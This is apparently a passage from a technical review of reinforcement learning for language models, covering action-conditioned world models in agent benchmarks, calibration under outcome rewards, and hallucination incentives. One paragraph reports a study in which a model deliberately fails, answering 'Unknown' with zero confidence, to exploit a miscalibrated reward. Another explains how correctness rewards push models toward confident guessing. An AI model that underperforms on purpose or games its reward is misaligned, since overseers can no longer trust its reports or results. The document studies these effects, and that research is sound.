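Comparing the checkpoints does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, however, because Meta's fine-tuning data already included successful software repairs by earlier versions of the model that had been through it. A better experiment would start from the mid-training checkpoint and train three copies without any imitation data. One copy would receive rewards for passing tests, and another, as a control, would receive random rewards. The third would train on execution traces for the same number of tokens, to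 show whether rewards for passing tests teach the model anything about program state that predicting traces does not.

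## Predicting what an action will do in agents' environments

A program trace records what one run did, but an agent working in a terminal, on a website or in a text game has to choose what to do next. It would help to know what each option would lead to. Action-conditioned prediction means stating what the environment will return, given everything so far and a candidate action. Formally, the model estimates

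p( oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ )

where each o is an observation that the environment sends and each a is an action that the agent takes.

Researchers often test this on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. If an agent standing at a drawer types "open drawer 2", the game reports that the drawer is open and lists its contents. If the agent is across the room, the game returns "Nothing happens." The game's rules determine whether the drawer opens, but the agent can only guess what is inside until it looks.

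### Rewarding predictions or rewarding success

Developers can reward an agent for predicting such replies, or only for finishing the task. It is unclear whether the second reward also teaches prediction. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent that can generalize across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. But an agent trained on one kind of task may not need to be that general. In ALFWorld, it could do well by opening every cupboard once and never repeating a command that failed.

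*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Qwen2.5-7B completed 81.0% of ALFWorld tasks after training on task success alone, and 87.9% when it was first trained to predict observations, using a method called RWML, and then trained on success. Training on success alone therefore left room for improvement. But the researchers measured prediction accuracy only before and after RWML, so we don't know whether training on success also made the model better at predicting.

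### Training on what the environment returned

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained a model to predict the results of actions without using any reward. At each step of an expert demonstration, the model proposed alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carried them out and recorded what the environment returned. The model first learned to predict these results with the ordinary next-token loss, and then learned to imitate the expert.

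This beat imitation alone in all eight environments and for all three models, with the same number of training steps. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 80.5% to 85.9% on ALFWorld, and from 63.3% to 78.1% on a version with unfamiliar settings. When the researchers added GRPO with success rewards in three of the environments, the models that had learned to predict stayed ahead. Training on explanations of the expert's actions that a model wrote without seeing any results lowered the ALFWorld score to 74.2%.

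RWML uses a reward instead. The model reasons about an action and writes the observation it expects. A separate network turns the predicted and real observations into vectors, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the two are similar enough and 0 otherwise, so the wording need not match exactly. This training raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the model received no reward for completing tasks. Human annotators, without knowing which model wrote each prediction, judged that 67% of the trained model's predictions contained everything important for the task, compared with 11% before training.

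When the RWML researchers trained on the same data with the next-token loss, however, success fell to 2.8%. Training that model further with success rewards raised success to 80.4%, no better than success rewards alone. The drop seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but they followed prediction with imitation of expert actions, which probably taught the model to act again. So training on correct observations doesn't reliably make a better agent, and much depends on how the model learns from them.

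Agents did much worse on ALFWorld when they were trained with a language model grading the predictions instead. One such grader gave full marks to a prediction that said only that the agent would see whatever was on the countertop.

Even exact grading can be misleading about what a model has learned. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for predicting the next state of text games exactly. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 73.6% where the action changed nothing, but only from 24.2% to 33.1% where it changed something. The reported averages imply that the action changed nothing in about 59% of test cases, so a program that always copied the old state could score up to 59% overall. The trained model scored 57%. Most of its improvement came from recognizing when an action would change nothing, which is useful to an agent but only a small part of knowing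 what actions do.

### Predictions inside the reasoning

The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict observations in terminals, search engines, software projects and other environments. In each training example, the model made a single prediction without calling any tools. The team then used the model as an agent, with no further training, and its scores improved on all seven benchmarks. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 53.6% to 64.9% on Claw-Eval, which tests a kind of agent work that the prediction training did not include.

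The team next searched the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench for explicit predictions and compared each one with what the terminal returned. The share of correct predictions rose with training from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before training, the model assumed the server chose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the recipient first, added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and solved the task.

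This is closer to evidence of a working world model than a benchmark score is, because the prediction appears in the reasoning just before the action it seems to guide. But each percentage covers only the turns where that model made a prediction. A model would also score higher if it made safer predictions or ran simpler commands.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that part of what such training teaches carries over between environments. They trained a model to predict only terminal output, and its score for predicting search results rose from 20.2 to 32.0 out of 100. The team concludes that the model learned how environments respond to actions in general. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn much about the world. A language model acting as judge supplied most of the reward, so the model may partly have learned what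 kind of answer the judge prefers.

### Does a better world model help later training?

In Gupta and colleagues' Rubik's Cube study, first released in December 2025, the networks that gained more from GRPO had often also trained on more data. Another comparison in the study, on the full-sized cube, avoids that problem. One group of networks learned only to imitate solutions, while a second group learned from the same solutions but also had to predict the cube's colors after every move.

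| Full-sized cubes solved | After imitation | With twice the imitation data | With GRPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Imitation and prediction | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

GRPO added 3.9 points for the networks that had learned to predict and 2.2 points for the others. When Gupta and colleagues divided a fixed amount of data between prediction and imitation, accuracy was highest with about an eighth of it used for prediction.

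In this case, a better world model before reinforcement learning did improve the result. But a cube is a favorable case, because the whole state is visible at the start, each move has only one possible result, and it is hard to see how a network could solve the cube without tracking its state. An agent looking for a knife in a kitchen can succeed by continuing to search, even without a good model of the kitchen.

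### Replacing the true result with a wrong one

An agent that improves after learning to predict may have benefited from the predictions or just from more training. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit published in September, by comparing four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first had no further training. The second trained with RWML's reward on true next observations. For the third, the researchers shuffled the observations across the training set, so the model might have to predict the result of opening a drawer but be rewarded for describing what happened when another agent heated an apple. The fourth also wrote predictions, but a coin flip decided each reward.

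All three trained versions saw the same prompts for the same number of steps. To measure prediction, the researchers had each model describe the effects of 1,200 new actions, and a language model judged whether each description was correct. They then let each model attempt every task 64 times. These are the results on ALFWorld when the game listed the available actions.

| | Prediction accuracy | pass@1 | pass@64 | Steps spent in loops | Failed actions |
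|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% | 63.3% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% | 19.5% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting than before training, yet the model kept 89% of the gain in pass@1. With coin flips, it kept 73% of the gain and reached the highest pass@64. Coin flips also raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, compared with 11 for true observations, so higher prediction accuracy alone doesn't show that a model learned from the environment's feedback.

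The result does not depend on GRPO. Che and colleagues also trained the model to match the token probabilities of a teacher that could see the next observation. The model scored 29.3% on pass@1 when the teacher saw true observations and 26.7% when it saw mismatched ones.

### What the trained agents have in common

Most of the shared gain seems to come from wasting fewer steps. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. The untrained agent used about 29, but the game carried out only about 11 of its actions, compared with 19 to 21 for the trained agents. With nearly twice as many actions carried out, an agent will find more knives even if training taught it nothing new about kitchens.

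Che and colleagues also found that trained agents compared two or more candidate actions more often. The untrained agent did so in 7.7% of sampled steps, compared with 12.3% after training on true observations, 9.7% after mismatched ones and 12.7% after coin flips. With 300 steps sampled per condition, the rise for mismatched observations could easily be chance. The change in loops is much larger and was measured over every step the agents took.

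It is odd that agents learn anything from coin-flip rewards, whose effects should cancel out on average, as with random rewards in mathematics. GRPO's clipping rule, one explanation proposed for the mathematics results, can't be responsible here, because the researchers made only one update per round of sampling, and clipping has no effect on the first update. Their training objective also included a small bonus for varied output, which pushes in the same direction at every update regardless of the coin flip. That might explain why the agents repeat themselves less, but it is less clear how it would explain why fewer of their actions fail. Repeating the coin-flip run without the bonus would test this explanation.

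### What correct observations add

True observations gave a pass@1 of 37.3%, 2.7 points higher than mismatched ones and 6.9 points higher than coin flips. The advantage over mismatched observations disappeared when each agent had eight attempts per task. Correct content therefore made single attempts somewhat more reliable but did not extend the range of tasks the agent could solve.

In a further experiment, Che and colleagues scored each prediction against the true observation but then assigned the scores at random within each group of eight. Pass@1 was 28.4%, close to the result with coin flips. So of the 26 points that training on true observations added, roughly 17 to 19 required no connection between a prediction and its reward. Another 4 to 6 came from rewarding predictions that resembled some real observation, and the last 3 from rewarding predictions that resembled the right one.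 The 3-point figure is the least certain, because their error estimates come from resampling tasks and don't cover differences between training runs.

Correct content did not help when the game no longer listed the available actions. One would most expect it to help there, because the agent had to work out for itself what was possible. The second environment, ScienceWorld, simulates science experiments and never lists the actions.

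| | ALFWorld without a list: pass@1 | pass@64 | ScienceWorld: prediction accuracy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0% | 1.1% | 36.7% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| True observations | 9.0% | 52.9% | 71.7% | 1.7% | 11.5% |
| Mismatched observations | 14.5% | 70.8% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 14.5% |
| Coin flips | 14.3% | 74.1% | 33.9% | 1.3% | 16.0% |

In both environments, the agent trained on true observations solved the fewest tasks of the three trained agents over 64 attempts. On ScienceWorld, its prediction accuracy nearly doubled while coin flips did not raise it, so the model clearly learned something from the environment. It still solved only 4 more tasks out of 200 than the untrained agent. But every version of the agent failed more than 98% of single attempts, so ScienceWorld was probably too hard for the model to show how much an agent gains from better predictions.

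The clearest evidence that the agents did not use what they had learned comes from 710 fixed moments in ALFWorld games, where Che and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true next observation and to a wrong one. The ratio of the first to the second was about 10,000 times larger (9.19 nats) after training on true observations than after training on mismatched ones. Yet when the two models reasoned before acting, they chose similar actions. In one game, the model trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave would not work and considered the stove, but then correctly used the microwave. Training can therefore improve a model's predictions of what its actions will do without the model using those predictions to choose actions. By the definition used here, such predictions are not yet a world model.

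### What the other researchers could reply

The RWML paper reports its own control, which kept the data and the amount of training the same but rewarded the model only for well-formed output. Success on ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to only 15.1%, compared with 32.6% for full RWML, and the paper concludes that the gains come from learning to predict. This seems to contradict the audit, since a format reward carries no more information about the environment than a coin flip does.

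GRPO may explain this, because it makes no update from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If 99% of the model's answers are well formed, all eight answers in a group earn the same format reward about 92% of the time. When coin flips set the rewards, all eight match less than 1% of the time. Training on the format reward may therefore have nearly stopped, while training on coin flips kept changing the model until the end. If so, the format-reward control rules out better formatting as the cause of RWML's gains, but not the side effects of continued training.

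A better reply is that the audit's judge ignored which objects the agent would find, because nobody can know that for certain in advance. But the RWML paper points out that guessing where household objects are likely to be is a main difficulty of ALFWorld, and its human annotators did count such details. A model could learn that knives are usually on countertops and get no credit for it in the audit. Mismatched observations could also teach some of this, since each one is a real description of a place and its contents, even though it doesn't show the result of the action. Coin flips teach nothing about the game, however, and they still produced most of the gain.

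The researchers could also object that the audit did not test their methods' main use, preparing a model for training on success. RWML's 6.9-point lead after success rewards might depend on correct observations even if most of the earlier gain does not. But coin flips raised pass@64 more than true observations did, and an agent that succeeds at least occasionally on more tasks gives GRPO more to reinforce. We can't know whether correct observations or a higher pass@64 would matter more until somebody adds success rewards to all four versions.

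The audit's choice of model also limits how far its results generalize. Qwen2.5-7B wasted so many steps that almost any change in its behavior could help. It also belongs to the model family whose mathematics scores rose most with random rewards. Che and colleagues did repeat the coin-flip test on real web pages, using a version of the model that reads screenshots. This version solved 80 of 201 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, up from 70, but the 95% interval for the gain is 1 to 19 tasks.

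A stronger agent has less to gain from breaking bad habits. The Qwen Team's model fixed 64.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before it was trained to predict and 67.9% afterwards. It can't have been failing at most of its actions, so better predictions could account for more of its improvement than they did for the 7-billion-parameter model's. Its share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, but the team reports no run with mismatched observations or random rewards to test whether that rise caused the better results. Testing whether success rewards alone teach prediction would require the same controls, because even random rewards made the model's predictions more accurate in ALFWorld.

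## Calibration before and after outcome rewards

A model that predicts what a command will do is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. If outcome feedback makes a model's outputs track the world, training on that feedback should bring its confidence closer to its success rate.

Calibration is separate from accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint of which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore usually report two numbers. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

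ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. The AUC, used earlier to score probes, is here the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The model that always claims 70% has an ECE of 0, which is perfect, and an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the median of 1, 2, 3, 4. One measure of the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of the answer "2.5". Another is agreement among sampled answers, such as how many out of 50 mean 2.5, regardless of wording. The third is the confidence the model states in words, such as "I am 90% sure".

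The three kinds of confidence can differ widely for the same answer. By the time a model has written out its reasoning, it has usually settled on an answer, so it gives the answer's tokens a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. A stated confidence is itself text, and a base model predicts it the way it would predict a person's claim to be sure. A finding that training helped or harmed calibration therefore applies only to the kind of confidence the researchers measured.

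### Why prediction produces calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models should be calibrated when researchers measure agreement. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favorite answer, counting every wording, but the text gives that answer only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is

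−(0.6 · log 0.7 + 0.4 · log 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to

−(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.4 · log 0.4) ≈ 0.673

An easy adjustment would therefore lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and pretraining should already have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, and offer only partial proofs of this.

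The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" start with different tokens, so lowering the chance of a Paris answer means changing the probabilities of several first tokens together. A model can estimate its likely answers for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation it hasn't yet worked through. The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that reason first or were trained with a different loss.

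More than 650 tests on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions mostly supported this. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. But even without post-training, base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most common answer was almost always right, though only a modest share of the samples gave it.

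Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. Without using the correct answers, they trained a small add-on to each of several Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

The theory concerns the answers in the text, which are not always true. The earlier base model gives a popular mistake 60% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time. If people write the mistake 60% of the time, the model predicts them perfectly. But over a hundred such questions, its most likely answer would have 60% confidence and never be right. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit and expect their theory not to cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Trivia and school mathematics can't reveal the problem, because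 the text is mostly right about them.

### Preference training is a different case

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a chart in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they no longer did after post-training with RLHF. Few similar charts have appeared since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documents for nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none.

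Nakkiran and colleagues' cleanest comparison also concerns preference training. They tested Mistral-7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training with DPO. Calibration was clearly worst after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction loss used in pretraining, so in theory it should do little harm, whereas nothing in DPO stops training from raising an answer's probability above the rate at which the answer is right. The other instruction-tuned models in the study were trained with various mixtures of methods, so their overconfidence can't be attributed to RLVR in particular.

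Tests of finished reasoning models have a similar weakness. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that four models from around the start of 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that more reasoning made them more overconfident. But they had no versions from before reinforcement learning to compare these models with. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse.

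### What RLVR itself does

Three studies measured confidence before and after training with a right-or-wrong reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on mathematics. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs the model needed from a third of the HotpotQA examples, and both from another third. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on HotpotQA and measured agreement.

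| Study | Kind of confidence | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Token probability | Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| | Stated | Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA copy | Stated | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| | Stated | Six untrained sets | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics copy | Stated | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 |
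| | Stated | Five untrained sets | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama | Agreement | HotpotQA and three untrained sets | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen | Agreement | The same | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Yu and colleagues, Mistral | Agreement | The same | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Calibration error fell on the subjects the models trained on, but this may be weak evidence against the common claim that RLVR ruins calibration, because the error can fall simply because accuracy rises. In Damani and colleagues' results, the copy trained on HotpotQA was right 63% of the time after RLVR, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would get exactly these numbers. The error fell because accuracy had risen from 40%. On the datasets it hadn't trained on, accuracy barely moved, so the extra confidence increased the error.

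Ma and colleagues therefore also used a measure that counts only overconfidence. Overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36 when measured by token probability but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 when measured by stated confidence. The AUC for both kinds of confidence fell on mathematics but rose on three coding benchmarks. Agreement hardly changed in Yu and colleagues' models. RLVR tends to make models assign higher probability to the tokens they write, but its effect on calibration depends on the measure and the subject.

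### Why GRPO need not rank right answers first

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) examined how GRPO affects whether a model has more confidence in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. They measured confidence as the average log-probability per token. As accuracy rose during training, the AUC for this ranking steadily fell.

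Their explanation is that, for each pair of one right and one wrong answer, GRPO pushes the right answer's log-probability up relative to the wrong one's, and it pushes equally hard regardless of the current gap. Training can therefore keep widening the gap in pairs that are already in the right order while leaving other pairs in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues prove that optimizing this objective does not guarantee a better AUC. They do not prove that the AUC must fall, and Ma and colleagues' coding results suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

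The remedy, CAPO, weights each pair by

1 / (1 + exp(gap / τ))

where the gap is the right answer's average log-probability minus the wrong one's, and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a pair with a gap of +2 gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair with a gap of −2 gets 0.88, so training concentrates on the pairs in the wrong order. In tests on two Qwen mathematics models, CAPO improved calibration by up to 15% for the smaller model, with accuracy about equal to GRPO's or better.

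CAPO also discards right answers to which the starting model assigns very low probability, on the grounds that they are probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns very high probability. This makes training more stable, but it again favors answers that resemble the training text, so the filter may discard a correct argument that hardly anyone would write.

### A reward that depends on confidence

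CAPO changes the probabilities of answers but does not train a model to output its confidence. That requires a reward that depends on that confidence. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model outputs. A right-or-wrong reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p regardless of q. Training can therefore move q to any value, as a side effect of other changes, without lowering the reward.

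Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, known as the Brier score. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Its expected value is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are as follows:

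| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Correctness minus squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.27 |

If the squared error counts double, a model can earn more by failing on purpose. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, with this weighting, the deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the chance of being right is below one half. They observed deliberate failure in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the hardest questions of their HotpotQA variant, accuracy was 21% with a right-or-wrong reward, 20% with the balanced reward and under 10% when the squared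 error counted double. Some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a reward for calibration alone, accuracy fell to almost zero.

### Results on trained and untrained subjects

Damani and colleagues call training with the balanced reward RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). These are their results for the copies trained on HotpotQA.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six untrained sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
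|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly matched RLVR's accuracy on HotpotQA and almost removed the calibration error. About half the error remained on subjects the model wasn't trained on, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

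RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis.

In later experiments by Ma and colleagues, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO, solving 33% of the AIME 2024 problems compared with 40%. They show that when a model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy and the update that reduces calibration error partly oppose each other. This is consistent with the formula above, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the answer tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. It solved 42% of the problems with an ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

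Yu and colleagues base the reward on agreement between samples instead of on a stated number. A right answer gets a larger reward when it agrees with the other samples for the same question, and a wrong answer gets a larger reward when it differs from them. This cut the average error to between 0.11 and 0.13 in all three models and beat RLVR on every dataset not used in training. But Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 27%, compared with 31% after RLVR.

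*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second confidence within its reasoning. The reward penalizes a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On subjects outside mathematics, the error of a Qwen2.5-7B model was 0.49 before training, 0.50 after RLVR, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC. Part of the advantage over RLCR may arise because the extra penalties encourage the model to understate its confidence, which helps if it is still overconfident. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 30% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 25%.

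On the new subjects, the same Qwen2.5-7B model had an AUC of 0.53 before training and only 0.54 after either RLCR or RL-ARC. Training had lowered its confidence in general but hardly improved its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Persona selection could easily produce that result, since a model imitating a modest author would express less confidence about everything. The copy that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA did better, with an AUC of 0.68 on subjects outside its training, perhaps because it had trained on questions with missing evidence and had learned to check for gaps. General modesty can't explain that improvement, because it would lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

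RLCR may have taught the model little that it didn't already encode. Before this training, agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers fairly well in Yu and colleagues' models, with average AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79. Stated confidence in Damani and colleagues' base model had an AUC of only 0.54. The two studies used different models and questions, but the difference suggests that scoring confidence mostly teaches a model to report uncertainty already reflected in how much its answers vary. The training would then be eliciting existing information, though it would still change what the stated confidence depends on.

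### Forecasts of real experiments

An answer key is fixed before the model answers, but many real outcomes involve chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a measured property of cells. They set the reward to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. The model can't increase this reward by failing on purpose, because it doesn't choose the result.

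With standard GRPO, the model was badly overconfident on genes it had not trained on, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. Three other algorithms, including GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, reduced the ECE to 0.04 or less. So even a reward that favors calibrated probabilities can produce an overconfident model, depending on how the algorithm processes the reward.

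For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model writes a group of two forecasts, one of 80% and one of 90%. The logarithmic reward averages −0.50 for the first and −0.54 for the second, because the second gets a much larger penalty when the event doesn't happen. But dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, which erases the size of that penalty. The 90% forecast then gets +1 whenever the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, an average of +0.6, so training favors it. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason, and adds that the division can also make forecasts too cautious when there are several possible outcomes.

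### What a scored confidence depends on

Outcome feedback can make a model's confidence track how things turn out, but only if the reward scores the confidence and the algorithm preserves that score. The gene experiment is the clearest case because measurements on cells determined the reward. When the reward comes from an answer key, the model learns how likely its answer is to match the key. RLCR would therefore teach Copy B, whose key contained popular mistakes, to be highly confident that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and Copy B would be perfectly calibrated when measured against that key.

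Low calibration error on a test set also does not show that confidence depends on the facts of each question. A researcher could test this more directly with HotpotQA by asking a model the same question twice, once with the paragraph that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant paragraph of the same length in its place. If the model's stated confidence depends on the evidence, it should drop when the paragraph is replaced, and drop more after RLCR than after RLVR.

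## Hallucination under rewards for correct answers

A hallucination is a confident false statement that a model makes when it could have abstained or expressed doubt. A model that answers 20 questions in 100 correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest has low accuracy but doesn't hallucinate. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate, because it can assign a low probability to an answer and state it without any sign of doubt. For example, if a user asks for a stranger's birthday, a model might give every date a probability of 1/365, which is perfect calibration. If it then states one date as fact, it will nearly always be hallucinating.

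Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly, and abstains on 10. An error rate of 22% sounds modest. But the model failed to answer only 32 questions correctly, and it gave a false answer to 22 of them:

22 / (100 − 68) ≈ 69%

So when the model lacked the correct answer, it gave a made-up one more than two-thirds of the time. From here on, "hallucination rate" means this share, though some developers use the term for the 22%.

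### Facts that the text states once

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that prediction training would produce others even if every sentence in the text were true. They compare writing a valid answer with recognizing one. Anyone can use a language model to sort answers into valid and invalid, by accepting those to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The test set for this sorting task is half valid answers and half random errors. If the model sorts a share s of them wrongly, then the share of false answers it writes is at least

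2s − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and the frequency of those answers in the text.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the other 364, so the model can only guess and s is about 1/2. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If people who write about birthdays always give a date, the bound is 1 − 2/364 − δ, which is over 99% for a calibrated model. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because that answer is far less common in the training text. Prediction training pushes δ toward zero, for much the same reason that it calibrates base models in Nakkiran and colleagues'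 account.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. It should rarely hallucinate on capital cities, which appear often in the text. The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so it fits birthdays better than most knowledge.

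A base model hallucinates in this way because it imitates people who have information it lacks. Somebody who puts a birthday in an obituary has usually looked it up. The model can reproduce the sentence and its confident tone without having the date. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve this, because writers admit gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's.

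### Why a guess beats an admission

Post-training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues again argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess scores better on average than "I don't know", which earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose among models, data and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

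RLVR usually uses the same scoring to update the model's weights directly. Suppose a model answers an obscure question eight times, guessing six times with one correct guess and saying "I don't know" twice. Under GRPO, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the five wrong guesses and the two admissions each get −0.38. Guesses therefore average about +0.13, so the update makes guessing more likely even though five of the six were wrong. If every guess had been wrong, there would have been no update. The updates therefore make "I don't know" less likely whenever a guess succeeds, and never make it more likely.

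A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)λ

This is greater than 0 only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold is 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. The usual RLVR reward has λ = 0, so its threshold is zero. That reward can make a model's answers more accurate, but it doesn't encourage abstaining when the model is unsure.

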